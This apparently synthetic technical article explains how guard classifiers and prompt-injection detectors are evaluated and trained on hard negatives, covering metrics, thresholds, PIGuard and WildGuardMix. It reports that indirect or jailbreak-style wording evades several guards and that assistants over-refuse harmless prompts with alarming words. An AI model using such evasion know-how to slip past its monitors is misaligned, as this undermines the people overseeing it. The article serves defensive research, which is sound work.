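# Training guard classifiers on hard negatives to reduce false positives

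## Guard classifiers and how their errors are counted

A guard classifier is a model, separate from the AI assistant it protects, that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chat assistants use guards to block harmful requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and to catch harmful answers before users see them. Guards miss some harmful texts. They also flag some harmless ones, often because these share words or a topic with harmful texts. One way to reduce false flags is to train the guard on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic, wording or form. Evaluating this method requires counting both the harmless texts the guard no longer flags and the harmful texts it now misses, but many published figures combine the two counts.

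### What a guard receives and returns

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a typical design. Its input has four parts (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023): guidelines that list categories of harm and explain what is safe and unsafe in each; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation itself; and the format of the reply. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. Meta built it by further training Llama 2, an ordinary language model, in its seven-billion-parameter version, on about three quarters of 13,997 prompts and answers labelled by its own experts.

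The instruction about whose messages to judge matters because a harmless question can draw a harmful answer. In the team's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should flag only the answer. An operator (the company running the assistant) can place a guard on the prompt, on the answer, or on both. A guard on the prompt can act before the assistant has written anything, but it has to infer from the request alone what the user would do with a reply. A guard on the answer examines what the user would get, but usually only once the answer is complete. Most assistants display their answers word by word, so a harmful passage may already be on the screen by then. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore presents a second version of Qwen3Guard that judges an answer piece by piece as the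 assistant writes it, with a modest loss of accuracy.

Assistants also refuse requests because their developers trained them to. This refusal is part of the assistant's answer, and the operator has no separate score to adjust. A guard's verdict comes from outside the assistant, and the operator decides what follows from it, for instance replacing the answer with a standard refusal. Harm and refusal also need separate labels. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Explaining the command and declining to answer are both harmless responses, so a harm label cannot identify the mistaken refusal. The WildGuard model labels harm in the prompt, harm in the answer, and refusal.

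The guard's errors and the assistant's own errors add up for the user. Rao and colleagues placed several guards around Tulu 2, an open assistant, and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the disguised style of attempts to get around safety training. Without a guard, the assistant complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. With WildGuard, it complied with 2.4% and refused 0.4%, which is one prompt in 250. A version of Tulu 2 with extra safety training and no guard did about as well, at 2.3% and 1.2%. Adding the strict version of another guard, Aegis-Guard, to that safety-trained assistant cut compliance with harmful prompts to 0.9% but raised refusals of harmless ones to 16.8%, nearly all of them from the guard.

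### Scores, thresholds and error measures

Behind the word "unsafe" there is a number. In Llama Guard it is the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its verdict. This number is the score, and the threshold is the score at or above which the guard flags a text. Once the operator has fixed a threshold, every text falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), harmful texts that the guard flags;
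- false positives (FP), harmless texts that the guard flags;
- false negatives (FN), harmful texts that the guard misses;
- true negatives (TN), harmless texts that the guard passes.

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless texts that the guard flags |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful texts that the guard flags |
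| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged texts that are harmful |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Some authors report the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful texts that a guard misses, or 1 minus recall. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards that examine the output of reasoning models, uses this rate alongside the FPR. According to the paper, a high FPR blocks legitimate use, and a high false negative rate exposes users to unsafe content.

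The FPR depends only on harmless texts and recall only on harmful ones, so neither changes with the proportion of harmful texts, but precision and F1 do. Some measures cannot be computed on a test set that contains only one kind of text. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of guards in finance, medicine and law, leaves the FPR undefined on the HarmBench test set because every prompt in it is harmful.

### A worked example

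Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guard has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The guard flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

| Recall | FPR | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
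| 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15.3% | 0.26 |
| 85% | 0.5% | 850 | 150 | 4,995 | 14.5% | 0.25 |

Halving the FPR at the same recall spares 4,995 harmless prompts and raises precision to about 15%. If the same change also lowered recall by five points, the guard would miss 150 harmful prompts instead of 100. That loss would barely affect precision and F1, which would still be far higher than before the change, because false positives make up most of the denominator in both.

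The same imbalance limits how much better recall can improve precision. A guard that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts at an FPR of 1% would still have a precision of only 9%. At 90% recall, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the guard's flags to be right. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that monitors networks for break-ins.

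Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful texts than real traffic does, which raises F1. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, the guard in the example would flag ten harmless ones and reach an F1 of 0.94. On the million prompts, the same guard has an F1 of 0.15. Rao and colleagues, like many others, report F1 for all their test sets. Readers can use those figures to rank guards on the test set, but an operator can't tell from them how many of the flags in daily use will be wrong.

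### Moving a threshold and improving a classifier

Raising the threshold makes the guard flag fewer harmless texts and, usually, fewer harmful ones. *ExpGuard* reports that the strict version of Aegis-Guard caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts in the paper's own test set with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, and 75.4% with a threshold that flags 5%. If those rates held for the million prompts above, the lower threshold would catch 319 more harmful prompts and flag 39,960 more harmless ones.

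Improving the classifier changes the scores themselves. Harmful texts score higher relative to harmless ones, so at a suitable threshold both kinds of error can become less frequent. This is commonly shown with an ROC curve, which plots recall against the FPR at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a guard along its curve, while better training can raise the curve. However, ROC curves can mislead when harm is rare. Lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.5% barely changes the graph, although it nearly doubles precision in the example. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall when harmless cases greatly outnumber harmful ones.

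Retraining a guard does not necessarily improve it in this sense. The Qwen team found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in its training data, from 1:1 to 2:1, led the guard to reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. Raising the threshold would have had much the same effect. If a developer adds thousands of harmless examples and the FPR falls, the guard may have learned a finer distinction, or it may only have become less likely to flag anything. The FPR alone is not enough to tell which happened.

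Qwen3Guard also shows how much a published score can depend on the threshold. The guard has three labels, safe, controversial and unsafe, and an operator can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For the largest version, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis test set. The line between harmful and harmless differs between the sets, which is a reason to offer two modes. But the headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode's score on each set. Using the same mode on all seven sets gives an average of about 86 for either mode, slightly below the 87.0 in the same table for PolyGuard, a rival guard.

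A guard can also rank texts well but have a badly placed threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares existing guards with LLaDA-Guard, a guard built on a diffusion language model. Qwen3Guard had the best average area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking over all thresholds, but it trailed LLaDA-Guard in F1 at a fixed threshold on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. An operator could recover some of that difference without any training by adjusting Qwen3Guard's threshold.

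A fair comparison of guards fixes one error rate and reports the other. One way is to set each guard's threshold so that it flags the same share of the same harmless texts, then compare recall. The other is to set every guard to the same recall, then compare false positive rates. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took the first approach, setting each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a corpus of real conversations, and then running the guards on 647 harmful requests, each in several wordings.

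| Guard | Requests flagged, plain wording | Requests flagged, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 59% |

At the same false positive rate (FPR), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranks last on the plain harmful requests and first on the indirect ones. Holding the FPR on harmless texts fixed makes the figures comparable, but the ranking still depends on which harmful texts are chosen.

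Recall over all harmful requests can also overstate the protection a guard adds, because flagging a request that the assistant would have refused anyway prevents nothing. Karne ran the indirect requests through Google's Gemma 4 and found that Qwen3Guard had caught 55% of those Gemma refused and 26% of those it answered.

### Collections for counting false positives

Four collections of harmless text recur in this work.

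- XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones in vocabulary, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful counterparts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote it by hand to find assistants that refuse too readily, and developers of guards have since borrowed it.
- OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, produced by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look alarming. It includes about 1,000 especially hard prompts, and 600 harmful ones that expose a model which simply refuses everything.
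- NotInject is for guards against prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text an assistant processes. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, assembled 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three words common in such attacks, such as "ignore".
- WildChat holds about a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. A sample of its harmless prompts stands in for ordinary traffic, where alarming words are less frequent than in the purpose-built sets.

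A guard's FPR depends on the collection used to measure it. Li and Liu found that the open-source injection guards they tested flagged more than 40% of the sentences in NotInject, all of which are harmless. Two other products, Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3, passed far more of these sentences but missed too many real attacks. Li and Liu therefore report accuracy separately for attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject. The collections are also small, especially XSTest and NotInject, which limits how small a difference they can detect.

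None of these sets of supposedly harmless prompts is perfectly clean. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of their candidate prompts had been harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed their filter still would be. WildChat needs more care because its users could ask for anything. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over it. One flagged 8.12% of user turns and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Manual checks found that most of the turns flagged by a single classifier were indeed toxic. A researcher who removes only what one classifier flags therefore leaves harmful prompts in the pool, and a guard's correct flags on those prompts count as false positives. When the target is an FPR of 1%, a few per cent of mislabelled prompts can badly distort the threshold.

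The date of the sample also matters. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end. It kept only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid traffic that was not really conversation.

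## Why harmless text with alarming words is flagged, and what a hard negative changes

A guard learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data. Suppose the word "kill" appears in many of the harmful training prompts and in none of the harmless ones. A classifier that flags every text containing "kill" then makes no false positives in training, so training doesn't push it to use the rest of the sentence. When a user later asks how to kill a mosquito, the guard flags the question. The classifier is relying on a surface feature instead of the meaning it should judge, which researchers call shortcut learning.

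Keyword search is the extreme case because it uses only words. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of GitHub comments and other posts for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 candidates left after removing text from AI review tools and the code's owners, 116 were false positives. In 53 of these, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or filters attacks.

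A trained classifier weighs many words together, but the alarming ones can still outweigh the rest. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so the weights show which words it relies on. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt injection detectors, examined the weights of a linear detector. Apart from very common words such as "and", the words with the largest weights towards "attack" included "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". The detector put the probability of an attack at 0.72 for a question about why a certain attack phrase is risky, and at 0.85 for a request for help writing instructions that resist attacks. People who work on security use the attackers' vocabulary, so they are the most likely to have harmless text flagged.

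For neural networks the evidence is less direct. *Safety Reconstructed* revealed XSTest questions to several guards a little at a time, from left to right. The "unsafe" score often jumped from near zero to near certainty when a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving that fragment within the prompt could reverse the verdict. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming cues, WildGuard flagged 23% and the largest Qwen3Guard 20%. Assistants trained to resist prompt injection can also wrongly refuse text because of alarming words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model with one such defence, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words like "ignore" or "override", including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files.

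### Counterfactual data and contrast sets

The remedy comes from earlier work on language tasks such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) revised documents to change the correct label while keeping most of the text. For example, a few different words can make a favourable film review unfavourable without changing the plot summary. Classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the revised ones, and vice versa, which suggests that each had learned features that merely accompanied the label in its own data. Training on both versions, known as counterfactually augmented data, prevents this because the plot summary appears under both labels and predicts neither. Gardner and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to testing. They edited test examples slightly to change the correct label, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed too.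 They called the resulting groups of examples contrast sets.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) summarises both studies and applies their findings to safety. It reports on a guard whose developers built their training data on this principle. In a guard's training data, the equivalent of the original and revised review is a matched pair of texts, one harmful and one harmless, that share topic and vocabulary but differ in purpose. An unpaired hard negative can have much of the same effect if the training data already contain harmful texts with the same words.

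### A classifier with two features

A small example shows what the hard negative does. Describe each text by two numbers: x₁ is 1 if the text contains an alarming word and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if its purpose is harmful and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Scores above 0 count as harmful and scores below 0 as harmless. A maximum-margin classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on each side. In mathematical terms, it minimises w₁² + w₂² on condition that every harmful example scores at least +1 and every harmless one at most −1.

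The classifier first trains on a harmful text with the alarming word, (1, 1), and a harmless text without it, (0, 0). The conditions are w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and b ≤ −1, which together require w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = w₂ = 1, with b = −1. The classifier relies equally on the word and the purpose because the two always occur together in the training data.

The hard negative (1, 0), a harmless text that contains the word, adds the condition w₁ + b ≤ −1. Subtracting this from the condition on the harmful text gives w₂ ≥ 2. The smallest weights are now w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, again with b = −1.

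| Text | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the alarming word | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Harmless, without it | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, with it | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful, without it | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

Before the hard negative is added, the harmless text with the word and the harmful text without it both lie on the boundary. Because their scores are equal, an operator who raises the threshold to pass the harmless text must also miss the harmful one. Adding the hard negative separates their scores and raises that of the harmful text, although the training data contain no harmful text without the word. In this case, one harmless example lowers false positives and improves recall.

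Adding harmful text without the alarming word, (0, 1), instead of the hard negative gives the same weights. Harmful requests in innocent wording therefore work just as well to stop the classifier from relying on the word. This matters because guards often miss such requests, as Karne's indirect requests showed. Either addition narrows the gap between the classes from about 1.41 to 1, which leaves the classifier less room for error on texts that fall between the training examples.

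Real texts often contain several alarming words. If two such words and a harmful purpose always occur together in training, the maximum-margin weights are 2/3 for each word and 2/3 for the purpose, with a bias of −1. The classifier then passes a harmless text with one of the words, which scores −1/3, but flags a harmless text with both, which scores +1/3.

A neural network has to infer harmful purpose from the whole text, which is harder than spotting a word, though the example assumes both are equally easy. If the network cannot infer the purpose, it cannot distinguish a harmful text from its harmless counterpart, and training on the hard negative can only lower the score of both. The network may also learn some other surface difference between the two groups, as a model in *The Autonomy Tax* did after training on harmless security documents.

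### Why a few hard examples count for so much

Developers usually train guards by minimising the logistic loss, which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct label. Let y be 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) be the probability of harm that follows from the score s. The loss is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

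∂L/∂s = p − y

so the push that an example exerts on the score equals the error in its predicted probability. For a harmless text, y is 0 and the push is simply p. A hard negative to which the guard gives a probability of 0.9 pushes with a strength of 0.9, and an easy harmless text at 0.01 pushes with 0.01. The hard negative moves the model about 90 times as much. This ratio describes the first steps of training on the example. Once the probability has fallen to 0.1, the push is a ninth of what it was.

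The gradient for each weight is (p − y) times the value of that feature. An easy harmless text without the alarming word has x₁ = 0, so it doesn't change the word's weight, however many such texts the developer adds. In the two-feature example, these texts lower only the bias, which reduces every score equally and has the same effect as raising the threshold. This may be why the Qwen team's extra safe examples moved borderline texts from unsafe to safe.

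A matched pair is a harmful text and a harmless text that contain the same alarming word. Suppose the classifier gives each a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The harmful text pushes the word's weight up by 0.5 and the harmless text pushes it down by 0.5, so the weight doesn't change, and neither does the bias. Only the harmful text has a harmful purpose, so the weight for that feature rises.

Some developers emphasise hard examples even more. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, trained some of their injection detectors with the focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by a power of the error. One design used a power of 2, which gives a factor of 0.81 for the hard negative above and 0.0001 for the easy text. But a mislabelled text can produce the same large error as a hard one. If someone has labelled a harmful request as harmless and the guard correctly gives it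 0.9, training pushes just as strongly in the wrong direction. Labels are least reliable near the boundary, where hard negatives lie. For example, Datta and Rajasekar consider one prompt in WildGuard's test set harmless, although it is labelled as an attempt to get around safety rules. The prompt is about translating a historical novel and tells the assistant to override all earlier requests.

### Finding trigger words: PIGuard

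To write hard negatives, a developer has to know which words the classifier relies on. PIGuard, a small detector of prompt injection, comes with a procedure for finding them. Its developers first called it InjecGuard, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, found that the models published under the two names give identical scores. The detailed results below come from the first version of the paper, by Li and Liu. The version published at the ACL conference, *PIGuard* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports a slightly different headline figure.

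The team started with 20 public datasets and added 435 generated attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and spreadsheet files, that the public data covered poorly. They then applied a five-step procedure they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free.

1. Train the detector on the collected data in the usual way.
2. Feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and no single token can be an attack, so any that the detector flags must be a trigger.
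3. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write harmless sentences that contain random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens.
4. Have a language model check the sentences and remove any that contain an attack.
5. Add the sentences to the training data and train the detector again from scratch.

The team generated 1,000 sentences, but their inventory of the training data lists 762, presumably those that passed the check. These make up about 1% of the roughly 77,000 texts. An error in the second step does little harm, because if the detector flags a word such as "book" by chance, the result is one more ordinary sentence about books.

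Li and Liu measured the effect on NotInject, on ordinary harmless text and on real attacks. Each figure for ordinary text and for attacks is an average over two test sets.

| Training data | FPR on NotInject | FPR on ordinary harmless text | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Collected data and generated attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Collected data and trigger-word sentences | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
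| All three | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The generated attacks improved recall but raised the false positive rate on NotInject by eleven points, as expected from adding harmful texts without harmless counterparts. Training with the trigger-word sentences reduced the number of NotInject sentences flagged from 121 to 43 out of 339. Recall also rose slightly, so a higher threshold cannot explain the change. The detector had to be retrained from scratch, because when the team only continued training the existing one on the new sentences, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject.

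Li and Liu also tried a general method for suppressing shortcuts, from Wang and colleagues (2021), on the same detector. It cut the FPR on NotInject to 13.3%, almost as low as the generated sentences did, but recall fell from 76.0% to 65.5%. Words like "ignore" are real evidence of an attack, so a detector that gives them too little weight can miss attacks. The generated sentences leave the attacks in the training data unchanged and add examples of the same words in harmless text.

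Adding more generated sentences reduced false positives but also lowered recall. With 500 sentences, recall was 80.6% and the false positive rate (FPR) on NotInject was 25.4%. With 2,000, the FPR on NotInject fell to 7.4%, but recall dropped to 71.1%, and the FPR on ordinary text was almost the same as with 1,000. The team chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

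NotInject is also a favourable test for this method, because GPT-4o-mini wrote its sentences with the same instructions that produced the training sentences. PIGuard may therefore have learned to recognise the style as well as to discount the trigger words. The team did find NotInject's trigger words differently, by selecting words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text and then having a language model and three human reviewers filter the list. A set of hard negatives from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera, is a more independent check. The FPR there fell from 12.1% to 8.9%, or about a quarter, compared with almost two thirds on NotInject.

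### False positives by number of trigger words

NotInject has 113 sentences for each number of trigger words. In Li and Liu's results, most detectors that can tell injections from harmless text have a higher false positive rate on sentences with more trigger words.

| Detector | One word | Two words | Three words | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
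| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompted as a detector | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 77.4% |

PIGuard still flags about twice as many sentences with three trigger words as with one. GPT-4o, a large general model without this training, flags fewer sentences with one trigger word, but its rate rises more steeply as trigger words are added. GPT-4o has slightly higher recall and average accuracy than PIGuard, but it took nearly eight seconds per text, while PIGuard took 15 milliseconds.

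We can learn little about trigger words from PromptGuard's row, because it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless text. Two other early detectors, from the companies deepset and fmops, had similar problems in Li and Liu's tests, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* later found that both flagged every harmless excerpt from software documentation in its tests. The fmops detector also flagged remarks about nice weather. A detector like this needs better training data or a better threshold before anyone looks for particular trigger words.

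Results from 2026 in *Safety Reconstructed* show the same rise in guards that look for harm in general. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged more NotInject sentences as the number of trigger words grew, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none at any number. To counter the shortcut, LLaDA-Guard's training objective compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so every word contributes to the training signal. This result is less impressive than it looks, however, because a guard for harmful content has little reason to react to words like "ignore", as the figures for Llama Guard 3 suggest.

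Hand-written rules can reintroduce false positives. The detection engine in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) flagged three of the 339 sentences (0.9%) before its developers added a component that recognises attack phrases by their synonyms, and 13 (3.8%) afterwards. For example, it flagged requests for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration, because "show" and "instructions" resemble the wording of attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions.

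### Mining hard examples from existing data

Developers can also look for hard examples in their existing data. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained a guard on about 127,000 examples to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They then had it judge each training text several times, with some randomness in its output, and counted texts that drew both correct and incorrect verdicts as hard. They used these texts to train the guard to prefer a correct verdict and its reasoning over an incorrect one, giving each text a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 that increased with its share of wrong verdicts. To find a wider variety of hard texts, they also used guards trained on different parts of the data.

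The hard texts include both harmful and harmless ones, so this method does not target false positives in particular. It can also miss the worst false positives. If the guard flags a harmless text every time, it produces no correct verdict to use as the preferred answer, so the text enters the set only if one of the other guards sometimes classifies it correctly. The logistic loss, by contrast, pushes hardest on these texts.

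The extra training had a small measured effect. It raised F1, averaged over the detection of harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, from 83.3 to 84.0 for the largest model and from 81.0 to 82.0 for the smallest. The smallest model's F1 on harmful prompts alone fell from 78.6 to 77.2. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rates for this step. Learning to reason made a much bigger difference. Before this step, the largest model averaged 83.3, compared with 67.5 for a guard trained on the same mix of datasets without reasoning.

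The team also had three people re-examine test examples on which GuardReasoner's verdict differed from the label. With the corrected labels, the largest model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while that of Llama Guard 3 rose by less than a point. The reviewers saw GuardReasoner's explanations and looked only at its apparent errors, so any correction would favour it. Even so, they judged many of those apparent errors to be mistakes in the labels. If the training labels are no better, some of the hard examples that the method selects are mislabelled, and the extra training teaches the guard the wrong labels.

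## Benign contrast prompts in WildGuardMix

GuardReasoner's training data includes WildGuardMix, a collection of about 92,000 labelled examples that the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and Seoul National University released in 2024. Rao and colleagues built it to train and test WildGuard. Other developers had already used hard negatives without publishing them. Meta, for example, focused Llama Guard 2's training data on hard examples, which it made by changing existing prompts so that their labels flipped. WildGuardMix made a large set of such examples public, and several later guards train on it.

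### Two kinds of contrast prompt

GPT-4 wrote the hard negatives in WildGuardMix, which are called benign contrast prompts. One kind resembles harmful requests on the surface and is based on the ten categories of harmless question that Röttger and colleagues devised for XSTest. Six of these categories appear below with examples from the training data.

| XSTest category | What the harmless prompt asks |
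|---|---|
| Homonyms | How to build a bridge in business relationships |
| Figurative language | How best to fire away with questions in a debate |
| Safe targets | How to strike a match without getting burnt |
| Historical events | What motivated the attacks of September 11, 2001 |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | Why people object to castles marrying |
| Fictional privacy | Captain Ahab's social security number |

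The other four are safe contexts, definitions, nonsense discrimination against a real group, and public information about organisations or people.

The second kind of contrast prompt discusses a sensitive topic in a safe way. The team lists one apparent example under copyright, a question about whether a student may write a sequel to a favourite book for a creative writing class.

The team asked GPT-4 for several varied requests in one category, explaining that some requests look harmful only because of a word or phrase, such as smashing a ball in tennis. The team did not give GPT-4 a harmful prompt to imitate, so the results are not matched pairs. For the harmful prompts, the team used a different instruction and a list of 13 categories of harm, such as cyberattacks and stereotypes, which they divided by hand into narrow topics such as body shaming. This procedure does not ensure that every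 harmful topic also appears in harmless text. Some contrast prompts are also easier than others, since "build a bridge" hardly sounds alarming, while "fire away" contains a word associated with violence.

### Disguised prompts, answers and checks

The team also used the WildTeaming framework to rewrite both harmful and harmless prompts in the disguised style of jailbreak attempts. Had they rewritten only the harmful ones, the disguise would have predicted the label, and a guard could have used it as a shortcut. One harmless prompt in this style is written as if by a mystery writer who wants to put a morally ambiguous character in danger, and it includes a content warning and several assurances about ethics.

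For 17,821 of these synthetic prompts, plain and disguised, the team collected one answer that refuses and one that complies. They sent each prompt to several language models with an added request to refuse or comply. The models often refused even harmless contrast prompts, so the request to comply described the prompt as nuanced but not harmful. Because each prompt appears with both answers, WildGuard can't predict a refusal from the prompt alone. In one example, a user asks how to cut through the noise to find the truth, and the assistant refuses because this might mean bypassing protected information. The correct labels are a harmless request, a refusal and a harmless answer.

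Some answers are hard to classify as refusals or non-refusals. The team trained a classifier on an early version of the data and found that most of its mistakes were on answers that helped the user but included warnings or caveats. GPT-4 then wrote more answers of this type, along with refusals of the same harmless requests. This is another form of hard-example mining, applied to the refusal label.

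GPT-4 also labelled the data, and the team used its labels to re-sort answers that had not turned out as intended. To check the labels, the team had people annotate 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on 92% of items for harm in the prompt, 82% for harm in the answer and 95% for refusal. The team did not report separate figures for contrast prompts in this audit. Human annotators agreed only moderately with each other about harm in the separate test set.

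The training set contains the following prompts.

| Type of prompt | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, written by GPT-4 | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Rewritten in disguised style | 15,778 | 15,750 |
| From real users of chat assistants | 944 | 944 |
| Written by annotators for earlier datasets | 2,130 | 7,361 |
| Total | 35,365 | 30,072 |

The training set has 86,759 examples, counting each answer separately and including the 3,501 items for the difficult kinds of answer. The disguised prompts are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless, but harmful plain prompts outnumber the plain contrast prompts by nearly three to one. Most of the harmless prompts written by annotators are ordinary requests for help.

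### WildGuard as a chat filter

Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an open language model, on this data. They also tested several other guards with the assistant Tulu 2, using the setup described earlier. When a guard flagged a prompt or an answer, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the assistant answered and the share of harmless prompts that it refused, first for Tulu 2 alone and then for the version with extra safety training.

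| Guard | Harmful answered, Tulu 2 | Harmless refused, Tulu 2 | Harmful answered, safety-trained | Harmless refused, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, strict | 12.4% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

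The strict version of Aegis-Guard counts doubtful cases as harmful, and the permissive version counts them as harmless. Switching from strict to permissive cuts refusals of harmless prompts from 40 out of 250 to nine, but more than doubles the share of harmful prompts that Tulu 2 answers. WildGuard does better than either version on both measures. Llama Guard 2 led to only one more refusal of a harmless prompt than WildGuard, so WildGuard's advantage over it is almost entirely in catching harm.

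However, the test favours WildGuard. The test prompts come from WildJailbreak, a dataset made with the same WildTeaming framework that produced nearly half of WildGuard's training prompts. The other guards had no comparable training on harmless prompts written in a disguised style.

### What the ablations can and cannot show

In an ablation, Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, each time leaving out one of the main sources of training data, to measure what changed. These are the F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

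| Training data | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of the five | WildGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| No plain synthetic prompts | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| No disguised prompts | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| No real users' prompts | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
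| No annotators' prompts | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |

The team concludes that every source is essential for high performance. The row without plain synthetic prompts is the most relevant to hard negatives, and its results are mixed. Average F1 over the five public sets falls by 2.5 points, entirely because of HarmBench, whose 239 prompts are all harmful. F1 rises on the three public sets that include harmless prompts. It also rises on WildGuard's own test, from 88.9 to 89.8 overall and from 91.7 to 93.4 on the plain prompts.

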